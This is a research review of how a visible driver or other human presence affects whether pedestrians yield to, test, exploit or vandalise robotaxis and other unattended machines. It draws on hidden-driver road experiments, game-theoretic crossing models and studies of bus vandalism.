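# How visible human presence changes how people treat autonomous machines

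## What it means for a machine to be unattended

An unattended machine works with no person visibly on board, beside it or in charge of it. The best-known examples are robotaxis, automated cars that carry paying passengers, usually with an empty driver's seat. Others include delivery robots on pavements and AI agents, which are software that pursues a task over many steps with little human input, often with access to someone's money or accounts. People used to encounter most machines with an operator present. Researchers have therefore asked whether pedestrians still give way when no operator is visible, and whether more people tease the machine, cheat it or break it. Much of the evidence comes from roads.

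In June 2018 a Ford van drove repeatedly through a car park where students walk at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany. In random order, the driver was either visible or disguised in a suit shaped like a car seat, so that the van seemed to drive itself. *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI* (Hensch, Neumann et al., 2019) reports interviews with 173 pedestrians who had just seen the van. Those who saw it with its driver visible felt slightly safer, but the driver's visibility explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. It made no detectable difference to how long pedestrians turned their heads towards the van. Only 52% of those who met the van with its driver visible reported seeing a driver, possibly because of glare on the windscreen.

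The Chemnitz experiment is a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which participants believe a machine is autonomous while a person secretly operates it. Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues (2016) explain in *Embodied Design Improvisation for Autonomous Vehicles* that the name comes from L. Frank Baum's novels, in which an ordinary man passes for a magical being. They used the method because California then required a human operator in the driver's seat of any self-driving car being tested, and pedestrians could easily have mistaken that operator for the driver. In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (2020), an experimenter secretly controlled a robotic wheelchair as it moved among people on foot. Researchers call this kind of study "hidden-driver" or "ghost-driver" when the machine is a car on the road and the driver is disguised as a seat.

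### Who is present

Visible human presence covers anyone others can see driving, riding in or accompanying a machine. These people do quite different jobs, which pedestrians can find hard to tell apart.

A driver controls the car and can wave a pedestrian across, sound the horn or get out. A safety operator sits in an automated vehicle ready to take over, and may look like a driver to anyone who glances in. People who see these vehicles regularly learn to tell the two apart. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people living in US cities where driverless cars operate. Twelve described safety operators who monitored the car while also taking notes, chatting or working on a laptop. One interviewee took a person writing things down in the driver's seat of a robotaxi from the American company Waymo as the sign that the car was automated.

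Experimenters have handled safety operators in different ways. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), a safety driver sat at the wheel of a self-driving car while a researcher on board watched the pedestrians and logged each decision to cross. In the field study reported in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the backup driver sat behind a lowered sun visor, out of pedestrians' sight. Both cars had a human in the driver's seat, so a record of who was on board would not distinguish them.

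A passenger in an automated car may appear to be controlling it when they are not. In *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio showed 59 people videos of an automated car whose display announced that it was stopping. The passenger was making a mid-air selection gesture, as if using a headset, which a pedestrian could read as a warning to stay back. Participants disliked having the passenger hidden behind a tinted windscreen; a light marking the automated mode worked better. In a related online study, *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues found that such gestures could also make pedestrians less willing to cross.

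Drivers also witness what happens inside the car. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) found in 18 interviews that riders treated the driverless cabin as a semi-private space, where they felt freer to pursue personal activities.

A walking handler accompanies a robot closely enough to step in. Bystanders have no tie to the machine, though they may film it, object to what someone does to it, or join in. Their effect can depend on whether the machine has a visible driver. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands. Groups looked at a car with a hidden driver for longer than lone pedestrians did, but at a normal car for less time.

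A remote operator watches, advises or steers the machine from somewhere else. Passers-by cannot see the operator, who can affect how they treat the machine only if they know or suspect that someone is there.

### Apparent and actual supervision

Actual supervision means that a human is watching the machine, while apparent supervision means that the people around it believe a human is watching. A machine can have either kind of supervision without the other.

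| | A human is watching | No human is watching |
|---|---|---|
| **People believe a human is watching** | An ordinary car with an attentive driver | A car whose occupant is asleep while it drives itself |
| **People believe nobody is watching** | A hidden-driver car | A robotaxi whose remote staff can assist but are not looking at that moment |

A robotaxi goes from unwatched to watched when a remote operator opens its camera feed, but a pedestrian beside the car has no way of knowing. Hidden-driver studies are possible for the same reason, since people outside the car can't tell a well-disguised driver from an empty seat.

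Eight of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described Tesla drivers misusing partial automation, which still needs human supervision. Some of the drivers were asleep, and others had hung weights on the steering wheel. *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which Lagström and Lundgren showed people photographs of someone in a driver's seat, ranging from a person gripping the wheel and looking at the camera to one apparently asleep. Lagström and Lundgren worried that pedestrians would take a sleeping or reading "driver" as a sign that the car was not about to move, which could be a dangerous inference with an automated car. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues proposed a similar experiment on the road, in which a person would eat, read or put on make-up in what looked like the driver's seat while a concealed colleague drove.

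People who see no driver do not always believe that a vehicle is autonomous. In Chemnitz, 59% of the people interviewed in the hidden-driver condition thought the van was driving itself. Two of the 30 pedestrians whom Rothenbücher and colleagues interviewed suspected remote control. Sirkin and colleagues drove 35 passengers around in a car with a partition that concealed the driver, and introduced a researcher in the back seat as someone monitoring the autonomous system. About a quarter of the passengers believed the car was fully autonomous. Another large group thought it was partly autonomous and that the researcher was controlling it.

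How people act is also an uncertain guide to what they believe. In *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), a British hidden-driver study, some pedestrians gestured to a car with no visible driver, apparently to thank it or to show that they meant to cross. They may have thought someone was watching, or they may have gestured out of habit. An experiment on supervision therefore has to ask people what they believed, preferably before revealing the disguise.

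### Four kinds of conduct

Much of the road research measures yielding and crossing, such as who goes first and how short a gap a pedestrian will accept. In playful testing, people wave at the cameras or jump out to see whether the car brakes, and they do it for the reaction. Exploiting a machine for gain means using its caution or its rules to get something, such as a place in the queue or a refund. Damage ranges from a kicked panel to a burnt car. When obstruction or teasing turns into harassment of an automated vehicle, writers often call it griefing, a word from online gaming.

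All four turn up in the interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, though under other headings. Of the 52 people interviewed, 19 described more caution around driverless cars, 17 described waiting for the car to pass, and 16 mentioned waving, staring or filming. Ten described people taking advantage, for instance by cutting a car off, taking its right of way or stepping in front of it on purpose. Fourteen described resistance, which included criticism on social media, changing route to avoid the cars, protest and physical attack. These figures count the people who raised a theme, so they don't measure how often these behaviors occur on the street. They also don't separate pedestrians who exploit the car by stepping out to save ten seconds from those who test it by stepping out to watch it stop. The resistance total combines acts that should be counted separately, such as posting angry comments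 and breaking windows.

These kinds of conduct probably respond differently to a visible person. Crossing in front of a car carries a risk of injury, and an empty seat may make a nervous pedestrian hesitate. A person who forces a robotaxi to give way relies on its caution, and perhaps on the absence of anyone who will object. Curiosity should fade as the cars become ordinary. Anger is harder to predict. In interviews, 17 people reported more frustration around driverless cars, for example when one got stuck, but 10 reported less, because the car did not react to their anger. A finding that pedestrians cross as usual in front of an empty-looking car is therefore weak evidence about vandalism.

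### What a clean test needs

To measure the effect of presence alone, an experimenter has to keep the machine, its motion and the setting the same, and vary only whether participants can see a person with it. The order of the conditions should be random or balanced. The experimenter should also check that participants noticed the difference, and record what they did as well as how they felt.

In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) examined whether cyclists notice when a car appears to have no driver. On a closed-off path in Delft, 37 cyclists each met the same Toyota eight times. The car approached at about 10 km/h and stopped roughly 1.5 metres from the cycle path. The driver was visible on half the passes and hidden by a seat costume on the other half. After the first four passes, 11 of the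 37 mentioned without prompting that the car had sometimes had no driver. Once the experimenters told them to look for a driver, the cyclists correctly judged whether one was visible on 93% of passes.

Even in this experiment, more than the driver's presence varied. The visible driver held the top of the wheel and looked straight at the cyclist, so any difference in conduct could have come from being looked at. Adding a condition with a visible but inattentive driver would separate the effect of presence from that of attention. Order also matters, because a few minutes' familiarity changed how the cyclists rode. They slowed to an average of 82% of their top speed on the first pass, but only to 87 or 88% on the next three.

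Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, had 1,133 people in British Columbia rate eight clips of pedestrians and cars at crosswalks. Every car had a human driver, but the survey described a random half of each person's clips as showing self-driving vehicles. Different people saw the same clip under different descriptions, so the car's speed and path could not explain a difference in ratings. On average, the self-driving label made crossings seem slightly less comfortable and safe. To cancel the effect on comfort, a car would have to leave the average pedestrian about 0.4 seconds more. The participants only watched and rated clips, so the results are evidence of how a description affects judgement, not of how people behave at a real crossing.

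Road experiments rarely reach that level of control, most often because the vehicles carry labels and sensors. Rothenbücher and colleagues fitted their car with a laser scanner, radar units, cameras and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". They had no condition with a visible driver, so their results cannot separate the effect of the missing driver from that of the equipment. Sensors are also a strong cue in daily life. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, 50 of the 52 residents named sensors as a way to recognise an automated car, while 34 named driverless operation. The sensors would still be visible with a person in the driver's seat. The Chemnitz van had a light bar on its roof, and 22 people thought its signals had something to do with the police. The difference in felt safety in that study was statistically significant only when the bar was flashing.

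The way automated cars move is another difficulty. They often stop where nobody else can see why, then start again at the same moment as another driver, which *Walking with Robots* (2026) calls "the halting problem". A person who pushes in front of such a car may be responding to its hesitancy, and would perhaps do the same to a timid human driver. Experiments are also limited because researchers keep speeds low for safety. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) notes this, and adds that field studies disagree on whether people cross differently in front of automated cars.

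Results also depend on novelty, time and place. In the Stanford study, 87% of interviewees believed the car was driving itself, well above the Chemnitz figure, and Hensch and colleagues suggest that people in Silicon Valley were more ready to expect such a car. The Stanford driver was cautious on the first day and more aggressive on the second, so driving style changed along with the date. Both studies took place on a campus in daylight, a poor setting for studying damage.

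The cars also had staff nearby. Four to six interviewers worked the Chemnitz car park, and guards stood at the entrances to the Delft site. At Stanford, according to Sirkin and colleagues, a coordinator shooed away people who came too close to the car or lingered too long. Their presence probably matters little for how someone uses a crossing, but it matters a good deal for teasing and vandalism, since a nearby researcher who moves people along is much like a walking handler.

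## Why a visible person might matter: five explanations and what each predicts

A driver can signal to people outside the car, might fail to stop for them, can be frightened or hurt, and can remember a face and call the police. An empty driver's seat removes all of these possibilities and, for now, is also an unusual sight. Each change could affect how people behave, and not always in the same direction. A pedestrian who relies on a nod from the driver should hesitate without one, while a pedestrian who worries about drivers' mistakes should step out sooner when there is no driver. If an experiment finds no average effect, opposing effects may have cancelled out.

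### Lost communication

*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) notes that the US Department of Transportation advises pedestrians to seek eye contact with drivers to confirm that they have been seen. This advice is based on the assumption that people use a driver's gaze, nod or wave to settle who goes first. If so, people would lack that information when the driver's seat is empty, and they would wait longer, hesitate more and feel less safe.

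There is some support for this. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) cites research in which drivers who made eye contact with pedestrians were more likely to yield. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* describes a survey at a zebra crossing in which 84% of pedestrians said they tried to make eye contact with drivers, though only 4% reported a hand gesture. Drivers also approached faster and braked less gradually when they had no eye contact. However, that finding is about how drivers respond to pedestrians, so it is little help in predicting what pedestrians do when there is no driver.

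Observers at the roadside see much less signalling than people report. In *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), pedestrians showed their intention in more than 90% of crossings, mostly by looking towards the approaching vehicles. They nodded or gestured in 15%, usually in reply to something the driver had done. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites studies in which only 3–4% of pedestrians tried to communicate explicitly with drivers. The figure was 17% of interactions in a station car park in Leeds where cars and pedestrians shared the space.

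A pedestrian who turns towards a car may want the driver's attention, or may only be checking the car's speed. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* points out that earlier studies had not separated seeking eye contact from being able to see the driver's eyes. Pedestrians may be able to rely on the car's movement alone. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* describes research in which pedestrians who had only the vehicle's motion to go by felt as safe with automated vehicles as with manual ones.

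This explanation is most plausible when limited to short distances and low speeds, where *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* argues that eye contact and similar signals become important. A missing driver should then matter when a car slowly approaches an unmarked crossing, and hardly at all when the car is 60 metres away and moving fast. A visible driver who is looking at a phone should help pedestrians little more than an empty seat does, and an external display (lights or text that show what the car is doing) should make up for much of the loss. If pedestrians cross readily in front of the distracted driver but hesitate when the seat is empty, something other than lost signals is responsible.

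### Lost threat

A visible driver might also matter because human drivers are dangerous. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse what happens at crosswalks when that danger shrinks. It treats crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side would like to go first but both do badly if neither gives way. As The Register (2016) summarised the argument, pedestrians hold back because they know human drivers may run them over. They know, or will soon find out, that automated cars will defer to them, so they can step out with impunity, and automated cars become slow and less attractive in cities. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thought this might also have a benefit, by encouraging neighbourhoods designed around people on foot.

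A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose that crossing first is worth *g* to a pedestrian, that a collision would cost *L*, and that the car fails to yield with probability *p*. Waiting is worth nothing. Stepping out has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, so it pays when

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a human driver fails to yield 0.5% of the time, the expected value of stepping out is about −4, and the pedestrian should wait. If a machine fails 0.01% of the time, the expected value is about +0.9, and the pedestrian should go.

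The conclusion depends on *L*, the loss from a collision. If *L* is 100,000, the threshold drops to about 0.001%, and the same pedestrian waits for both the machine and the driver. The conclusion also depends on how likely the pedestrian thinks a collision is. Someone who distrusts software may think the machine is more likely than a driver to hit them, and an empty seat will then make them more careful.

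The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball's analysis also depends on pedestrians recognising automated cars, and that people may keep waiting while automated and human-driven cars share the streets. In the example above, a pedestrian who cannot tell the two apart faces the average risk, so stepping out would be worth the risk only once about 82% of the cars were automated. An empty driver's seat removes the protection this uncertainty gives automated cars, because pedestrians can then see which cars are the cautious ones.

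Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. A robot that stops for everyone makes little or no progress once people learn that they can push in front of it. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the problem as a series of small games, which they later called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle move towards the same point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to advance one square or two. Each turn carries a penalty for lost time, and a collision carries a much larger one. Their choices lead to one of four new positions, so the value of the current position depends on the values of those four. A computer can calculate these values by working backwards from the point where the paths cross. In the solution, both sides choose partly at random and become more likely to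 yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to yield.

In *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, Camara and Fox describe a perfectly safe vehicle that always yields and so never gets through a series of pedestrians. In their basic model, the vehicle can make progress only if it has a small chance of deliberately hitting someone, which they reject as unethical. They suggest replacing that rare, terrible penalty with a frequent, mild one, such as sounding the horn or driving close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable. The model still works with the milder penalty because the pedestrian loses something by not yielding.

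Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this model with a real automated vehicle and 27 people, each of whom crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the participants had to take tiny steps so that they were slow too. A passenger could stop the motors by releasing a switch. The pedestrians behaved as though a collision were only as bad as losing three seconds, whereas the vehicle was programmed to treat it as equal to losing 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been trying to avoid an uncomfortable near miss, or may have trusted the passenger to prevent a collision.

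The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three stops in 540 crossings of a very slow vehicle is thin evidence, but it suggests that people who see a safety operator may become bolder, because the operator's job is to stop the car from hitting them. On this explanation, the chance of a collision restrains pedestrians, and a visible person can raise or lower that chance.

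Hulse places Millard-Ball's argument in an older debate about risk compensation, the disputed idea that people take more risks when safety measures make an activity less dangerous. The 267 people Hulse surveyed did not think pedestrians were less vulnerable around automated vehicles. Hulse also observed 330 people meeting automated shuttle pods in a shared space in London. Those who crossed in front of the pods were bold at first and then less so, which Hulse took as a sign of uncertainty and discomfort. This suggests that people don't immediately exploit the pods, though people who rarely meet them have had little chance to learn how cautiously the pods drive.

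This explanation predicts that pedestrians will accept shorter gaps as they learn from experience that the cars always stop, and will go back to waiting for longer gaps if the operator makes the cars more assertive. If regular users of a street remained as careful as newcomers after months of driverless traffic, that would be evidence against it. The explanation doesn't cover damage to parked cars, which are no threat to anyone with or without a driver.

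### Lost victim

People may treat a machine worse when they cannot see anyone who would suffer. Taking a driver's turn is rude to the driver, and spitting on the windscreen of an occupied car insults the person inside. When the car is empty, the person harmed may be a distant shareholder or a future passenger. The offender then has less reason to feel guilty and does not see anyone looking frightened.

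Researchers can study this with virtual figures by showing everyone the same figure and changing only what they say is controlling it. In these experiments, a human controls an "avatar" and software controls an "agent", a looser use of the word than in "AI agent". *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled such comparisons and found that avatars generally had more social influence than agents, according to *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*. (The lead author is Jesse Fox, not the Charles Fox of the crossing experiments.) The review also covers studies of social presence, the feeling of being with a real other person, and about half of them found that this feeling was stronger when participants believed a human was in control.

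Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, object that the 2015 analysis combined perceptions, emotions, task performance and physiological measures into a single outcome. This matters here because a person can feel less accompanied by a machine without being more willing to hurt it. Zhou and colleagues analysed 23 kinds of response separately, using studies in which the human and the artificial partner performed equally well.

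*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a preprint, reports that people were 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful towards artificial partners than towards humans, for example when splitting money. Moral engagement, including guilt, was 0.38 lower. Willingness to rely on the partner differed by only 0.02 and strategic play in economic games by 0.09, and neither difference was reliable. People therefore seem to bargain with machines much as they do with humans but care less about what happens to them, which is what we would expect if people see no victim. However, the two moral findings rest on only nine and eight studies, and keeping more of the money is very different from kicking a robot.

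Felnhofer and five colleagues found a different result for behaviour in a meta-analysis of 20 immersive virtual reality studies, with 911 participants in total. Participants who believed a human was controlling a virtual figure felt more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations, and rated the figure more favourably, by 0.30, but did not behave differently towards it. The researchers conclude that the belief affects deliberate responses but not automatic behaviour. If they are right, the absence of a human victim should matter little to a pedestrian who instinctively steps back from a moving car. It should matter more to someone deciding whether to demand a false refund. Laboratory experiments on cheating examine this kind of choice directly.

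A passenger asleep in the back of a robotaxi would make a good test of whether people hold back to avoid harming someone. The passenger could get hurt but cannot signal, drive or identify anyone. If concern about harm explains the restraint, people who notice the passenger should leave the car alone more often than they would an empty one. They should also show more restraint when they know that a particular person will bear the loss, even if they are certain that nobody will find out what they did. If an alert passenger makes a difference and a sleeping one does not, fear of a witness is the better explanation.

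### Lost guardian

In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, in which a direct-contact crime such as theft requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place without a capable guardian. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the offence, even unintentionally, so a neighbour or a bus driver may be as effective as a police officer. The theory explains how crime can rise when everyday life leaves more targets unguarded, even if no more people are inclined to commit it. Robotaxi fleets leave more targets unguarded by putting expensive cars on the street all night with nobody inside.

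Economists express a guardian's effect in terms of the expected cost of an offense, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that breaking a robotaxi's sensor carries a $1,000 penalty and a 2% chance of getting caught, so the expected cost is $20. If a person in the car raises the chance to 20%, the expected cost becomes $200. A legislature could reach the same $200 by raising the penalty to $10,000 and leaving the chance at 2%.

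Raising the chance of getting caught and making the punishment harsher can increase the expected punishment equally. But the American criminologist Daniel Nagin's reviews of deterrence research found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A teenager deciding whether to kick a car may not know the fine but can see whether anyone is watching. If Nagin's finding applies to unattended machines, harsher punishment would be a poor substitute for having a driver present.

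British bus companies ran something close to this experiment when they began running buses without conductors. For the Home Office's *Crime as Opportunity*, the researcher Sturman examined 99 double-decker buses in Manchester and scored each seat for holes, tears and writing. On the upper deck, driver-only buses averaged 5.12, while the other three types, which had a conductor on all or most journeys, averaged between 1.97 and 2.70. The driver-only buses were also the newest, so vandals had less time to damage them.

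Every bus had a driver, so passengers on the driver-only buses knew that a member of staff was on board, but the driver could watch the upper deck only through mirrors. On the lower deck, close to the driver, the same buses had a damage score of just 0.22, about the same as one type of conductor-operated bus and lower than another. On every type of bus, damage was worst at the back seat of the upper deck, where other passengers could not see what someone was doing. Having a person somewhere on the vehicle was evidently not enough to prevent damage where nobody had a good view.

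Greater Manchester Transport did not assign conductors at random, and a single person scored all the damage. Young passengers also preferred the worst-hit seats. Sturman estimated that under-16s made up 21% of passengers upstairs and 14% downstairs on driver-only buses, but that gap is far too small to account for damage more than 20 times as great.

Cameras later took over part of the conductor's job. In November 1985 the bus company Go-Ahead Northern fitted video equipment to one driver-only bus in the north-east of England. Poyner, in *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism*, describes how staff took the tapes to schools, identified the children and made some parents pay. One father refused to believe that his daughter had written on a window with lipstick, but paid £25 after he saw the recording. Only two of the depot's roughly 80 buses ever had working cameras, and three had dummies, but by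 May 1987 the depot was repairing a third as many seats as a year earlier.

Poyner's explanation is that children did not know which buses had cameras and thought the risk too great on any of them. Staff had told visiting schoolchildren that all the buses had them. The apparent supervision seems to have worked, although there was little actual supervision. The evidence is limited because the repair records began after the first camera was installed, Poyner had no comparison depot, and the company was running school visits at the same time. The cameras also had consequences that children heard about. Barker and Bridgeman (1994), reviewing ways to prevent vandalism, concluded that surveillance works especially well when offenders expect immediate reprisals, but warned that it may move the damage to easier targets.

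The guardian explanation predicts that people will mistreat unattended machines most at night and in quiet places, where no bystander replaces the missing driver. Telling people that a remote operator is watching should discourage damage only if they think the operator can do something about it. A person who plainly cannot see or report the offender should have no effect. A visible person should also make little difference to how pedestrians ordinarily cross the street, since someone using a crosswalk has no punishment to fear.

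### Curiosity

An empty driver's seat can also make people curious. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work on curiosity appeared mainly in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that people explore things that are new, surprising or puzzling, and that their interest declines with repeated exposure. Someone who jumps in front of a robotaxi may want to see what it does. That person need not despise the car or have thought about the police, and may be just as curious about a strange-looking car that has a driver.

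Soni and Fox's participants could have been curious in this way when they forced the emergency stops. But they were testing a human's reactions, so a visible person does not necessarily stop people from playing. A safety operator who jumps or shouts may be more entertaining than software that brakes smoothly every time.

The best evidence would come from following the same people for months. The curiosity explanation predicts that they will wave, stare and step out less often as the cars become familiar, and that visitors will do these things more than residents. The threat explanation predicts the opposite for stepping out, because residents will have learned that the cars stop. If both are true, the total number of incidents might stay level while the people responsible change from curious newcomers to impatient regulars. Observers could tell the two groups apart by noting who continued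 across the road after stepping out.

### Predictions by kind of conduct

The table shows what each explanation predicts when a machine loses its visible person and nothing else changes. A driver who would get out and confront an offender counts as a guardian, so the threat explanation covers only the threat of a collision.

| | Yielding and crossing | Playful testing | Exploiting for gain | Damage |
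|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost communication** | More hesitation at close range and low speed; a display helps | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| **Lost threat** | Shorter gaps accepted, increasingly so with experience | More stepping out, because the car will stop | More wherever the gain depends on the car giving way | No change for a parked machine |
| **Lost victim** | Slightly less courtesy | More teasing; less if a passenger is visible | More cheating, even when detection is impossible | More; less if someone inside could get hurt, even if asleep |
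| **Lost guardian** | Little change where crossing is legal | More where nobody else is looking | More where a witness could have reported it | More at night and in quiet places; less if people believe someone is watching |
| **Curiosity** | Longer looks and slower crossing at first | A rise that fades with familiarity | Little change | Little change, apart from accidents during play |

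## Road experiments with a hidden driver

Hidden-driver studies test some of these predictions on passersby who have not volunteered for a study. They provide the most evidence about crossing, some about playful testing, and little about damage or exploitation for gain. Later studies followed the design that Rothenbücher and colleagues used at Stanford University in the winter of 2015.

### How the Stanford team did it

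The idea for a seat costume came from a prank video on YouTube. The researchers shaped wire mesh into a car seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. They used only thin black fabric around the driver's head, so the driver could see out. The driver wore black clothes and gloves and held the bottom of the wheel to steer, where people outside could not see the driver's hands.

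The car was a Volkswagen e-Golf with sensors and stickers that served only to make it look autonomous. The driver practised the route in ordinary clothes, got used to the costume in a quiet spot, and then drove the route in costume when no pedestrians were about. The team also trained the driver to accelerate in a way that was safe but would make people notice the car.

The experiment took place at two sites on campus: the exit of a car park, where cars have to stop for people on the pavement, and a traffic circle that fills with cyclists between lectures. Because it was difficult to get the car and a pedestrian to arrive at the same moment, a coordinator watched for people walking towards the exit and radioed the driver their direction, distance and speed, and whether they were alone. The driver then set off in time to reach the pavement just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Three cameras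 on or in the car and a fourth across the street filmed what happened.

Afterwards, interviewers spoke with anyone who was willing. They first asked people to describe their experience at the crosswalk, then asked what they had noticed about the car and how they thought it was moving. They asked last whether the car was moving on its own and whether people could tell that it had no driver. This order matters because asking about a missing driver gives the answer away. However, the interviewers explained the purpose of the study before asking anything, which may also have given some of it away.

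The design borrows from sociologist Harold Garfinkel's "breaching experiments", in which a researcher breaks an everyday expectation and watches how people cope. Rothenbücher and colleagues thought the usual routine would fail when a pedestrian and a driver would normally look at each other. Pedestrians might then try to repair it by searching for a driver, staring at the empty seat or asking other people about it.

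### What people did in front of the car

The cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at the car park and 18 at the traffic circle. Of the 30 who gave interviews, 24 (80%) had noticed that the car had no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself. At least two people therefore believed the car was driving itself without being sure that the seat was empty, presumably because of the stickers and sensors.

Most people crossed in front of the car along what looked like a normal path. Only two of the 67 clearly walked around it, both on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and then briefly started again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Both looked for a driver to sort out the confusion. Others slowed down or paused when the car restarted, and one described waiting to see what it would do, starting to cross, and stopping again when it moved.

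People were forgiving of the car. Only one person seemed upset when it crept forward, and even that person was less annoyed than they would have been with a human driver, saying "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction". Of the 13 interviewees who described the car's driving style, 12 used positive words such as "safe" or "smooth". Theories about a missing victim predict that people will treat an empty car worse, but people may have been lenient because they had nobody to blame. Novelty may also explain the leniency, since the same pedestrian called the autonomous car a really interesting concept.

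Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people coped because they already cross at night and at other times when they cannot see the driver. That is plausible, but the study had no visible-driver condition, so the crossings were "normal" in the researchers' judgment. Seven of them watched the footage together and looked for patterns. They did not measure how long people waited or compare walking speeds with those in front of an ordinary car. Pedestrians at the car park also had the right of way, so the traffic rules allowed them to walk on.

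### Comparisons with a visible driver

In Chemnitz, Hensch and colleagues compared a hidden driver with a visible one, a comparison missing from the Stanford work. They also put a matching cover on the passenger seat so that the two front seats looked alike. They found a small difference in how safe people felt, which may understate how much a driver matters to people who see one. Only 52% of interviewees reported seeing the visible driver. When the driver wore the costume, 79% reported seeing no driver, so at most 21% thought they had seen someone. The costume therefore changed what about 31% of people perceived. If a missing driver affects only those who notice, the average difference between the two groups is about a third of the difference that noticing makes. This correction is rough because people may register a driver but not remember it a minute later. However, interviewees did not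 often bring up the driver themselves. When explaining their ratings, 25% said they had seen no hazard, 19% mentioned the van's low speed, and 9% said the lack of a driver made them feel less safe.

The finding that a visible driver made no detectable difference to head movements is weaker than the number of pedestrians suggests. The cameras recorded 1,526 people, and the researchers could see which way 1,018 of them were facing. They left out everyone who never looked at the van and everyone who looked at it the whole time, which reduced the sample to 389. If an empty seat makes some people stare continuously, or draws looks from people who would have ignored an ordinary van, this step removed the people the empty seat affected. The team did not examine whether or how people crossed.

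Li and colleagues also compared a hidden-driver car with a normal one, in the Netherlands, and concluded that pedestrians did change their behaviour. Groups looked longer than lone pedestrians, but only at the hidden-driver car. This may be because people walking together leave routine checking for traffic to one another but point out anything odd. If so, an unattended machine gets the most attention from groups, who are also the most likely to show off. But the study measured looking, and a long look may mean worry, curiosity or a wish to take a photograph.

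A study of cyclists in Delft by Berge and colleagues helps to separate the effect of a missing driver from the effect of looking for one. In the first four passes, before the experimenters mentioned automation, the cyclists looked at the car for 27% of the ten seconds before they passed it. In the next four, when they were looking for a driver, that rose to 45%. They also slowed down slightly more, to an average of 84% of their top speed instead of 86%, whether or not a driver was there, so the task of checking the seat apparently slowed them. However, the uninstructed passes always came first, and in the later ones the cyclists also had to read letters from a sign, so looking for a driver may not be the only cause of these differences.

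People who know that driverless cars are on the road may be more cautious around every car, including those with drivers. An experiment that alternates hidden and visible drivers on one street would not detect this effect, because people would be more cautious in both conditions.

### Crossing without a signal

*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) examines how people cross in everyday traffic when neither a driver nor a display signals to them. The researchers' hidden-driver car stopped at a crosswalk without showing lights or text, and every pedestrian crossed in front of it. Some were surprised, and others did not notice anything autonomous about the car. A short account that goes with the video, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), adds that people crossed with little hesitation and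 that most paid little attention to the car's appearance. The researchers concluded that a car's motion may be signal enough in routine encounters.

This counts against the strong form of the lost-communication explanation, since a missing driver should matter most when the car is close and slow. But when a car has already stopped, pedestrians can see that it is giving way. It is harder to judge a car that might or might not be giving way, as the two people who walked around the Stanford car had to do. They looked for a driver only when the car's movements became confusing.

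The largest British study, *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. A hidden driver took a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham campus, past three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing place, driving gently and giving way to everyone. The car had no display on some circuits, and on others it showed a smiling face with text saying the car was giving way, a light that moved like an eye, or a picture of a car with a plain text message. The researchers coded the behaviour of 520 pedestrians on video and received 64 survey responses.

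Only four of the 520 people crossed behind the car. More than 80% in each condition kept their walking speed, although a few stopped in the road to take a photograph. On average, people took 7.6 seconds to cross with no display and 8.5 seconds when the car showed a face. They also looked at the face for longer. Large and colleagues attribute the extra time to curiosity, because people rated the face well for clarity.

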